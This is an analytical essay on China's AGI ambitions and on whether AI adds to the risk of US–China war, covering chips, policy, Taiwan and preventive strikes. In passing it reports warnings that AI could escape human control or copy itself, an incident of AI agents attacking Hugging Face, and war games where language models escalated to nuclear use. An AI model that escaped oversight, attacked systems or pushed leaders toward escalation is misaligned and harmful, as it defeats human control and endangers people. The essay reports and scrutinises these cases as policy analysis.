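The AI+ initiative, for which the State Council issued detailed guidance in August 2025, follows the same logic. Its name stands for AI plus manufacturing, AI plus scientific research and so on. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, says Xi Jinping sees AI as something that helps a huge number of industries. Sheehan thinks China's leaders care about AI far more than any other technology, but that, unlike Americans, they don't ask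 whether every new result means AGI is close.

AGI has a small place in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030 and came out in March 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of comments by China specialists, Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. One clause encourages researchers to "explore" ways of developing AGI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. But a forum post titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* points out that the clause is less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. The government's work report for 2026, which sets out the year's priorities, doesn't mention AGI.

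The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), is also ambiguous, because *tongyong* means "general-purpose". The term can refer to human-level AI, but also to any system that handles many kinds of task, as today's chatbots already do. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, prefers the broader meaning even for the 2026 plan.

In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI, accepts the broader meaning for 2017 but rejects it for 2026, because the new plan lists "general-purpose large models" separately. Officials would hardly have needed to explore a path to such models, since Chinese companies already sell them. So the term probably refers to something beyond present AI, though not necessarily to superintelligence. Zheng Nanning, a professor who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, says AGI would not only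 process data but also sense its surroundings, including the people in them, and act and adjust accordingly, which a very good robot might be able to do.

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025) makes the strongest case that Beijing is serious about AGI. It cites local AGI programmes that began in 2020, Shanghai's official list of AGI subfields, and AI+ milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. It also argues that adoption and frontier research support each other, so focusing on adoption doesn't prove that Beijing is indifferent to AGI.

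That last point is correct, and it weakens any argument that rests only on the AI+ slogan. The rest of the case depends heavily on translation. The city of Beijing's measures to promote *tongyong* AI, for example, mostly offered ordinary support for computing, data and applications. The Jamestown Foundation also quotes Xi's call to the Politburo to "win the advantage", but he was talking about AI in general.

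### Spending and chips

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers do not have AGI as their goal. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) reported that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, which averages about $160 billion per company, roughly nine times Alibaba's annual figure.

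Chinese state funding does not close the gap. RAND describes an $8.2 billion state fund for AI start-ups, about what the four American companies planned to spend every five days. A newer national venture capital fund is much larger, at $138 billion, but it is not only for AI, and within AI it emphasises robotics.

Beijing has started to pool computing power, but the effort looks little like the Manhattan Project. Its national computing network is meant to connect public and private data centres and send work to those with spare capacity. Local governments had built many data centres without checking whether anyone needed them, and Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China writes in the DigiChina collection that these scattered sites compete for the same scarce chips. The network can help a hospital or a small firm find spare computing power. It is less useful for training a frontier model, which requires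 a great many chips working closely together, preferably in one place. The Five-Year Plan includes exploring "ultra-large" computing clusters, which would be more useful for that purpose.

The closest thing China has to a Manhattan Project, a comparison Chan makes, is its effort to make almost every part of the semiconductor supply chain at home. Chinese chips made up nearly 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had 90 percent or more before 2023. But Chinese factories still can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips. Using older machines raises costs and ruins more chips.

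Beijing's treatment of Nvidia's chips is better evidence of its priorities than its spending. After Washington allowed sales of the H200, the Chinese government required companies to get approval before buying any. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, infers from remarks by the American commerce secretary that Nvidia had sold no H200s in China by the spring of 2026. American conditions on the sales may have contributed. Still, a government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power within two or three years would want every good chip it could get. Beijing seems willing to slow its own laboratories now to reduce its future dependence on American suppliers.

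### Efficiency, adoption and robots

Chan thinks China is running several races other than the one to AGI, including one to get more out of each chip. Many Chinese models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the model processes each token, so running it takes less computing. Developers also store the model's numbers less precisely, which saves memory but can make the answers worse if taken too far. Chinese companies need these methods more than American companies do, though both use them.

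Chinese companies are also racing to win users. Their open-weight models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. In China, more than 600 million people use generative AI and more than 30 percent of larger manufacturers use AI, according to official figures in Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026). These figures come from state media and don't show how much each person or company uses AI.

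China also wants to put AI into machines. Unitree, a Chinese company, said it made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Local governments pay for centres where people operate robots remotely to produce training data.

Chan and Sheehan are persuasive about what Beijing wants AI for now. But many Chinese scientists think AI must learn from the physical world to reach human-level intelligence, so they see factory robots as a step towards AGI. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes how one city's use of AI in industry and public services could support this route. The route would probably be slower than the one American companies expect, since a robot can't practise a task thousands of times faster than real time. A government that followed it would look very much like one that cared only about adopting AI.

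### What the companies aim for

Chinese AI companies talk about AGI much more openly than officials do. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors at a closed meeting in May 2026 that he was devoted to building AGI, according to a leaked transcript that Thompson cites. The remark is fairly good evidence of his intentions because he didn't expect it to become public, though he was seeking money from the people he was speaking to. DeepSeek has bet on three paths to AGI: mathematics and coding, natural language, and models that handle images and sound as well as text.

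*Trump on superintelligence*, by the blogger jacquesthibs (2026), reports that Zhipu, also called Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Shortly before Zhipu went public, when it had an incentive to sound ambitious, its chief executive, Zhang Peng, described a loop in which an AI acts in the world, learns from the result and changes its own model. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has a similar idea and has announced a plan to reach superintelligence. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, says it is aiming for AGI and for customers abroad.

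Chorzempa, who called himself an outlier, told Thompson he thinks Chinese companies are more serious about AGI and self-improving AI than most people believe. He said they see themselves as fast followers who leave the hard problems of safety and security to the Americans and plan to reuse the solutions. This is worrying if the Americans don't solve those problems, or solve them and keep the methods secret.

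The companies also need revenue. Graylin reports that Zhipu earns over 60 percent of its revenue by installing models on customers' computers. He also argues that Chinese laboratories compete with each other far more than they coordinate. Jacquesthibs has the impression that the laboratories now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Alibaba is at least a partial exception.

Some Chinese AI researchers feel that they are in a race. In September Liu Shengyu, who writes low-level software at DeepSeek, wrote in a viral blog post that AI would soon do his job as well as he could. He reasoned that if he stopped, other companies would build the same thing, so he had to join "the cruel arms race". He also compared Anthropic's control of the best AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* reports that most of the readers' comments supported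 him. Liu fears Anthropic much as Anthropic fears the Communist Party, and this gives him the same reason to keep building AI. But he wants the best AI to be open and cheap, which does not fit with China seeking sole control of it.

### The Qiushi essay

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the global governance of AI by Qing Yuan (青原 (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*). Qing Yuan warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The journal repeated the passage on its website 11 days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

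The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay, in which Qing Yuan spends much more space on faked recordings of politicians, cyberattacks on water and power systems, and the gap between rich and poor countries. The essay recommends keeping AI under human control and setting red lines, but does not recommend slowing down. It suggests that countries build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. Some readers took the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. Some translate the Chinese phrase as the looser "intelligence burst".

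China's internet regulator had already warned in 2025 that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, copy itself and compete with humanity for control, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). But in a September 2026 essay, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, worried most about deepfakes and influence campaigns that could disturb social stability. Thorbecke notes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that Chen did not mention human extinction. Chen also called AI the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States.

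It's hard to say whether the *Qiushi* essay makes a race more or less likely. A government that takes an intelligence explosion seriously has more reason to fear losing control, and that fear makes restraint more attractive in the two-state game from the discussion of superintelligence. But it also has more reason to fear that a rival will build superintelligence first, and the people who urge America to race also believe in an intelligence explosion.

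Beijing now seems to think that AI is dangerous but that China must catch up anyway. So even if China isn't racing to superintelligence, it could still refuse to slow down, because it wants the economic benefits and doesn't want to stay behind. But regulators have delayed Chinese companies before. Sheehan told ChinaTalk in *China’s Mythos Moment* that in 2023 companies held back models for three to six months while officials wrote rules for generative AI. Most of the testing those rules require is for political and social content.

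### Possible export limits and talks with Washington

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced AI models, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Ten days later Xi praised openness in a speech in Shanghai but also called for measures to prevent misuse.

Beijing could keep its best models at home by limiting overseas access. Officials might do this to protect a valuable industry or prevent misuse, so it would not prove that they were preparing a secret project. Stopping DeepSeek or Moonshot from publishing their strongest models even within China would be a much more worrying sign.

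China and the United States have also begun to talk about AI. In November 2024 they agreed not to hand decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. CNAS reports that when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they discussed AI and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. In September, shortly before the two met again in Washington, The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) described talks between the US Treasury and Chinese economic planners. Those talks focused on financial stability and misuse by criminals and other hostile groups, and had not yet covered loss of control or self-improving AI.

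Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said they agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. The short Chinese record of the meeting adds little detail. None of this shows whether China is racing, because a government that was behind would have good reasons to talk whether or not it intended to race. A Chinese offer to let foreigners inspect its large data centres would be much stronger evidence of restraint.

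### Could a race be hidden or late?

Chinese laboratories can work on self-improving AI without calling it that, so a search of Chinese documents for "recursive self-improvement" alone can miss such work. Qian gives the example of the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory that feeds records of its AI agents' work back into their training. Its system reportedly discovered over 100 new neural network designs in two days. The institute presented this as part of the AI+ initiative. MiniMax, a company known for its commercial focus, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. Qian doubts that either is hiding anything, since automated programming is useful to people who have never thought about AGI.

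China could also be hiding its efforts deliberately. ChinaTalk imagined a scenario in which a powerful Chinese model never leaves the laboratories and ministries, and outsiders hear only rumours. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* warns that the United States and its allies lack the means to follow Chinese AGI research in enough detail. DeepSeek's rise shows how much outsiders can miss. But Graylin says that the Chinese government had little idea of what DeepSeek had discovered either, which suggests that DeepSeek's work was not a state project.

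New algorithms are much easier to hide than computing power. In May 2025, the United States had about five times as much AI computing power as China, so an American company using a fifth of the US total would have had as much as all of China. To match that company, the Chinese government would have to take nearly every AI chip in the country from its current users, and people would notice when their chatbots stopped working. A secret project could still succeed with far less computing power if it found much better methods or copied most of them.

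The shortage of chips also makes China's intentions harder to read. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that a lack of advanced chips and memory holds China back most, and that cheap electricity and plentiful engineers can't make up for it. Leaders who wanted AGI but couldn't get the chips would spend modestly, stress efficiency and praise robots, but so would leaders who didn't want AGI. Scientists with few chips also have a reason to prefer theories in which chips matter less. Beijing's reluctance to buy the H200 suggests that the shortage isn't the whole explanation, but Beijing's attitude could change once Huawei can supply enough of its own chips.

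A race would most plausibly begin with China starting late. CNAS finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the main goal of China's AI community, and may never be. Those priorities can change quickly, as they did with chips. Beijing had supported chipmaking for decades, but according to Chan, American restrictions on Huawei and then on chip exports turned this support into a national emergency effort. An American model that was visibly improving itself might prompt a similar effort on AGI. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted by Qian, fears that if China became convinced of AGI's importance late, it would have to sacrifice more to catch up and might do something dangerous.

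### What a state-led project would look like

CNAS recommends that the United States develop a better way to track the inputs to AGI. Several changes would suggest that Beijing had begun a project of its own:

- Officials move advanced chips from many companies into one or two very large clusters under a single command.
- Beijing suddenly lets companies buy all the foreign chips they can get.
- Leading laboratories stop publishing papers and open models, and their researchers stop attending foreign conferences.
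- A senior official or new agency receives a budget and a deadline for AGI.
- Companies that normally compete are told to share their methods and staff, or give up profitable products to free computing power for research.

Most of these signs could be innocent. American companies stopped publishing much of their research for commercial reasons, and a large cluster may just serve many customers. A public deadline would be clear evidence, but a government that wanted secrecy wouldn't announce one. If chips were diverted from paying customers at the same time as the best researchers stopped publishing, that would be much harder to explain as ordinary business.

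## Does AI add much to the ordinary causes of war?

Great powers fought each other for centuries before computers existed, and the United States and China could go to war without AI playing any part. How much danger AI adds depends on what already pushes states towards war and what holds them back.

### What usually makes states fight

Territorial disputes end in war more often than other disputes, as the political scientist John Vasquez has argued since the 1990s. AI creates few new territorial disputes, because a country doesn't need its neighbour's land to train a model.

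Changes in power are dangerous too, but mostly between states that already have something to fight about. In 1914 German leaders feared that Russia's army would soon be too strong for them. But Britain let the United States overtake it economically without going to war, and the two countries settled their border dispute over Alaska in 1903. Most of the worry about AI and war is about changes in power, because AI could speed them up.

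Alliances can deter an attacker, but they can also draw more countries into a war, as they did in 1914. Leaders sometimes seek conflict abroad when they are in trouble at home. Argentina's unpopular military government invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 partly for this reason, though researchers disagree about how common such wars are.

Trade gives countries something to lose by fighting, but it did not keep Britain and Germany at peace in 1914. Losing trade can also provoke a war. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 after Washington cut off most of Japan's oil. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, cites Japan as a state so desperate that it started a disastrous war. He thinks Chinese leaders might feel similarly desperate if they faced a decisive loss in the race to AGI.

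American controls on chips are the closest thing in AI to the oil embargo on Japan, but so far the comparison is weak. Japan's navy could not sail without oil, whereas China's armed forces can operate without Nvidia's best chips, and Beijing has made it harder for its own companies to buy some of them.

Nuclear weapons are the strongest restraint on war between great powers, but they may restrain small wars less than large ones. *Revisiting the stability-instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare* quotes the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who thought nuclear weapons might cause a "spate of smaller wars" even while they deterred nuclear attacks. If AI-guided drones made a small war cheap, two nuclear powers might think they could safely fight one, though Waltz was not confident that they could keep it small.

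### Do arms races lead to war?

The best-known evidence that arms races lead to war is Michael Wallace's 1979 study of 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. An arms race preceded 28 of the disputes, and 23 of those 28 ended in war. Only three of the 71 disputes without an arms race did. Scharre applies Wallace's definition of an arms race to AI.

Critics soon objected to Wallace's method because he counted each world war as many separate wars between pairs of countries, so the two world wars supplied most of his cases. When Paul Diehl repeated the analysis in 1983 with different rules, only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war. Ten of the 13 wars in his data began without such a build-up.

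A correlation between arms buildups and war would not prove much anyway, because countries that expect to fight buy weapons. Suppose weapons have no effect on whether a pair of countries fights, and that of 100 pairs, 20 are hostile and 80 are friendly. Among the hostile pairs, 80 percent build up arms and 50 percent go to war, compared with 10 percent and 5 percent of the friendly pairs.

| | Number of pairs | Expected wars | Share that fight |
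|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that build up arms | 24 | 8.4 | 35% |
| Pairs that do not | 76 | 5.6 | 7% |

In this example, the pairs that arm fight almost five times as often, but the weapons cause none of the wars because the arms race is only a symptom of hostility.

Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing countries that are already rivals. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison did this in 2005 and still found that rivals in an arms race were more likely to fight. That is decent evidence that arms races themselves add some risk of conflict, though some rivals are much more hostile than others. Susan Sample found that the link between military build-ups and war largely disappeared after 1945, most likely because of nuclear weapons.

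These studies counted ships, guns and soldiers, so they are a poor guide to AI. Scharre told Rodriguez that the real contest in military AI is over which organisation has a culture that can adopt the technology. The research would apply better to a general military build-up. China's official defence budget has recently grown by about 7 percent a year, above the rate Wallace considered normal but below the 10 percent he required for an arms race.

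### Six routes from AI to war

In July 2025 Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak published *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. According to the summary by RAND, where they work, they considered these possibilities:

- AI gives a state a large advantage, which tempts it to attack.
- A state attacks to stop a rival from gaining such an advantage.
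- AI reduces the human and material costs of war, so leaders hesitate less.
- AI causes economic and social upheaval, and leaders divert people's anger abroad.
- An AI system takes military action that nobody intended.
- AI advisers give leaders wrong or very hawkish advice.

Burdette and colleagues think none of these routes is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and human oversight and international institutions reduce the risk further. These are good reasons, but they apply to any new military technology, and they count more strongly against some routes than others.

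Opponents adapt to a new advantage, so it gives a state less reason to attack than it seems to. Weisiger argues that war is so competitive that even a perfect intelligence would find few easy victories, so he expects little preventive conflict over AGI. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette (2026) advises American forces to use AI for mass, deception, mission command (which leaves decisions to junior commanders) and cyber resilience. Of these, deception and resilience mainly help an army survive an attack.

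Fearon thinks AI-assisted hacking could be a mild force for peace. If AI helped both sides break into each other's military systems, no general could be sure that a complicated operation would work, so starting a war would be riskier.

A more serious concern is that AI could reduce the losses from war. In the earlier bargaining example, a state that expected its chance of winning to fall by 0.15 did not attack, because the two sides would have lost a combined 0.2 by fighting. If robots and drones halved those losses to 0.1, the same state would do better to attack. But robots would not reduce the losses from a nuclear war, so this matters most for wars that leaders expect to keep small.

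Upheaval at home can lead to war only if the country also has a dispute abroad. Argentina's generals, for example, had an old territorial claim to the Falklands. A government facing mass unemployment but no such dispute would probably focus on welfare and policing, and might want peaceful relations with its neighbours meanwhile.

Mueller sets accidents aside because he thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. Even after an accident, somebody has to decide to fight. AI could make that decision harder. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had attacked a Chinese ministry instead, Beijing would have had to guess whether Washington intended the attack. It might have waited for an explanation in a quiet year, but perhaps not during a crisis over Taiwan.

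Burdette and colleagues conclude only that AI is unlikely to trigger a war directly. Their conclusion would still hold if an AI system made an existing crisis much worse.

### When states attack to prevent a change in power

Mueller thinks the AI race will lead to more war only if AI gives leaders a stronger motive to use force and they also decide that force would serve them better than the alternatives. In many alarming scenarios, the motive is explained carefully but the decision to use force is assumed.

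Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined that decision in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked how leaders would judge the expected change in power, whether force would prevent it, what harm using force would bring, and whether conflict with the rival was coming anyway. They applied these questions to three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war was low. The later version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusion.

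They also found that a state was more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. This is the reverse of the usual fear that the country falling behind will strike first. The finding makes sense if AGI is as useful as its advocates expect, because its owner would have better weapons and defences and would lose less by attacking. The country without AGI would have to attack a stronger opponent.

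The danger depends heavily on what leaders believe. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the study's finding that an attack is most likely if leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting reward for being first. An attack is less likely if AI spreads slowly. Clark sees a dilemma in teaching leaders how powerful AI may become, because it could also make them more willing to bomb a rival's data centres.

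Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest historical parallel. The table gives a rough comparison on three of the four questions.

| Possible attack | Expected change in power | Would force prevent it? | Likely cost | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States on the Soviet programme, 1945–49 | Very large | Doubtful | A war in Europe | No |
| United States on the Chinese programme, 1963–64 | Large | For a time | A war with China | No |
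| Soviet Union on Chinese nuclear sites, 1969 | Large | Doubtful | A war with a nuclear power | No |
| Israel on Iraq's reactor, 1981 | Large | For a time | Fairly low | Yes |
| Israel on Syria's reactor, 2007 | Large | Probably | Fairly low | Yes |
| United States or China on the other's AI, 2026 | Disputed | Doubtful | Possibly nuclear war | No |

Expected losses predict whether an attack happened much better than the size of the expected change does. HuffPost similarly argues that, for several pairs of rivals, fear of an immediate and destructive conventional war outweighed fear of a nuclear war later. It also notes that Iraq rebuilt its nuclear programme after the Israeli strike, and that inspectors destroyed it only after the Gulf War of 1991.

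The fourth question, whether conflict seems inevitable, helps explain American restraint in the 1940s. *Historical Trends on Preemption* mentions the diplomat George Kennan's view that Stalin was much less of an adventurer than Hitler. A leader who believes that has a reason to wait. But the strongest explanation it offers, which none of the four questions covers, is that Americans had a deep moral aversion to starting a war.

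Such attacks are not rare. In the three decades before 2012, the United States, Israel, Iran and Iraq planned or carried out strikes on nuclear programmes in five countries, according to the introduction to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. This record suggests that a weak country risks attack if it builds something its enemies fear, but that the United States and China face much less risk.

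AI also meets the conditions less well than the bomb did. An AI industry includes many data centres, whereas a reactor is one building, and copies of a model can survive the destruction of the computers that trained it. Mueller adds that Beijing might not want to stop American progress, since it could let the Americans take the lead, steal what they learned and put AGI to better use. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

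Still, American strategists have started to discuss attacks openly. In his 2026 report on AGI, Jacob Stokes wrote that in some circumstances the United States should consider military strikes on Chinese data centres, even before China had AGI. He recognised that such strikes might lead to a general war.

Sabotage is a more likely preventive action than bombing. An attacker might corrupt software, damage a power supply or threaten researchers, and hope nobody can prove who did it. Mueller thinks threats of retaliation do little to deter such attacks. But an operation small enough to hide will usually do less damage, so it may slow a rival without stopping it. The greater danger is that the victim finds out and retaliates too strongly.

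Defences against sabotage and bombing cost money whether or not an attack comes, and some of them alarm rivals. Mueller prefers measures that cause little alarm, such as spare capacity and better ways to trace an attack.

According to Patell and Guest, estimates of preventive war vary dramatically, with those of Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and Burdette's at the low end. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) sees a lot of hype in the AI industry's claims about deterrence and cites Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's paper as an example. The lower estimates deserve more weight, but they are less independent than they look, because Burdette and Mueller both helped write the article on the six routes and have each written separately on preventive attack. Fearon and Weisiger, who work at universities, provide better confirmation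 of the lower estimates.

### Taiwan

China and the United States would most plausibly fight over Taiwan, and AI is the newest part of that dispute. The Chinese Nationalists retreated to the island in 1949 after losing a civil war to the Communists, and Beijing has claimed it ever since. Communist forces shelled islands held by the Nationalists in 1954 and 1958, before Taiwan had a significant chip industry. National identity, geography and American promises were enough to cause those crises.

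Chips came later, and Taiwanese factories now make about nine tenths of the world's most advanced processors, including Nvidia's. This gives every large economy a reason to keep the peace, including China, which buys huge numbers of ordinary Taiwanese chips. An invasion would be a bad way to get the advanced ones, because the factories need foreign machines, materials and engineers, and might not run for long under occupation even if the fighting left them intact.

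Export controls weaken this restraint a little. If China cannot buy Taiwan's best chips, it loses less when a war stops the factories, while American AI companies lose almost all the chips they depend on. A Chinese leader who cared mainly about the AI race might see some advantage in that. But the war would also put China's trade, its government and possibly its cities at risk, so an undecided leader would have to value that advantage enormously for it to persuade them to go to war.

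AI makes the factories more valuable to both sides. It could also improve China's targeting of American forces, though Fearon expects AI to help defenders more. Most important, AI could affect when Beijing acts. China might act sooner if it thought American AI would make an invasion hopeless by 2030, but it would do better to wait if it expected its own factories and robots to give it the advantage.

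Ferguson's fear that Xi might strike early depends on both the first of these beliefs and China's old claim to Taiwan. China would still want Taiwan without AI, and the United States might still defend it. But if China had no claim to the island, a Chinese leader who feared American AI would have little reason to invade it rather than turn to sabotage, espionage or more investment at home.

A war over Taiwan could still involve attacks on AI companies. Mueller points out that either power might strike the other's AI industry to coerce it or weaken its economy. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States, which did not start over data centres. The targets of a war are poor evidence of its cause, because armies attack whatever is useful to their enemies.

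### AI advice and nuclear weapons

AI could affect decisions about war by firing automatically in self-defence or by advising the people who decide. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that, in the nuclear case, machines might miscalculate, cause accidents, bypass the points at which people can stop an escalation, or speed up a war beyond human control. It adds that the relationship between AI and stability may change as people gain experience with the systems.

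Public alarm has grown faster than the evidence. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of danger, stood at 85 seconds to midnight in 2026, compared with 12 minutes after the Cuban missile crisis. The clock reflects its keepers' judgement, not a probability. The article predicts that AI will not start a nuclear war soon and identifies human decisions as the problem.

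Even if governments keep their promises to leave people in control of nuclear launches, a person can approve a launch after relying on AI for the warning, the analysis and the list of options. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Hirsh (2025), in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, that he knew of no standing Pentagon guidance on whether or how AI should be used in nuclear command systems. Hirsh also reports that experts worry it is getting harder for armed forces to separate nuclear decisions from conventional ones. If they are right, an AI tool that an army bought to choose conventional targets could also affect a nuclear crisis.

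Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution ran war games in which five off-the-shelf language models acted as strategic decision-makers. Most tended to escalate, and she told Hirsh that the models seemed to understand escalation but not de-escalation.

Transcend (2026) describes a King's College London study that used newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders of nuclear-armed countries in a standoff like those of the Cold War. Nobody told them to escalate or to win at all costs, but they used nuclear weapons readily. They seldom launched an all-out attack, and they sometimes reduced the violence but never gave in.

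These games are good evidence that a general-purpose model can give dangerous advice without any hostile instruction, but they can't measure how often a president would follow it. A model also loses nothing if a city is destroyed, and it may treat the exercise as a game or a story, in which backing down would make a dull ending. A game that offers many ways to attack and few ways to negotiate will also produce more attacks from any player. To tell whether the models are unusually aggressive, researchers need people to play the same game under the same rules.

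By December 2026, companies had replaced all of these models with stronger ones, which might behave better or worse. The risk is greatest when a tired or frightened official has only a few minutes to decide and no time to question the AI's advice. AI could then remove one of the last chances to end a crisis that had other causes.

### A separate cause or an amplifier

Few forecasts separate AI from the other causes of war. *Great power conflict*, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives one of the clearer estimates, putting the chance of a new great-power war at about one in three over roughly 30 years. It draws on forecasts and statistical models, and names advanced AI as something that could add to the risk by changing the balance of power. The estimate covers wars between any great powers, so the figure for a war between the United States and China alone would have to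 be lower.

A one-in-three chance of war over 30 years, spread evenly, is about 1.3 percent a year. If AI raised the yearly risk by half, to 2 percent, the chance over 30 years would be about 45 percent. A small yearly increase could therefore matter a great deal, but it would be nearly impossible to detect, because even at 2 percent most decades would pass without a war.

AI could add to the risk of war in two ways. It could be a separate cause that adds roughly the same danger to any pair of powerful states, or an amplifier that multiplies the danger that already exists. Suppose the yearly risk of war is 1 percent for two states with a serious territorial dispute and 0.1 percent for the same two without one.

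| How AI affects the risk | Yearly risk with the dispute | Yearly risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1% | 0.1% |
| Separate cause that adds 0.5 points | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Amplifier that doubles the risk | 2% | 0.2% |

If AI only amplifies the danger from an existing dispute, settling the dispute removes nine tenths of the danger, including most of what AI added. If AI is a separate cause of war, more than a third of the danger remains after the dispute is settled, and governments need an agreement about AI itself.

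Most of the evidence suggests that AI amplifies the ordinary causes of war. Nearly all the routes to war examined at RAND require a hostile rival, an old claim or an existing crisis before AI can do much damage. The position of America's allies also supports this view. Britain and France have nuclear weapons and are far behind the United States in AI, so an American monopoly on superintelligence would leave them at its mercy, just as it would America's rivals. Yet nobody seriously expects either country to attack American data centres. They trust the United States enough, or have enough other ways to influence it, that falling behind does not look like a reason for war.

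A rapid intelligence explosion could weaken that trust. If one government seemed weeks away from being able to disarm everyone else, even a friendly country might wonder what the next president would do with that power. AI would then come close to being a cause of war in its own right. Even so, a friendly country would probably ask for inspectors first, while a rival with missiles already aimed at the United States might not.
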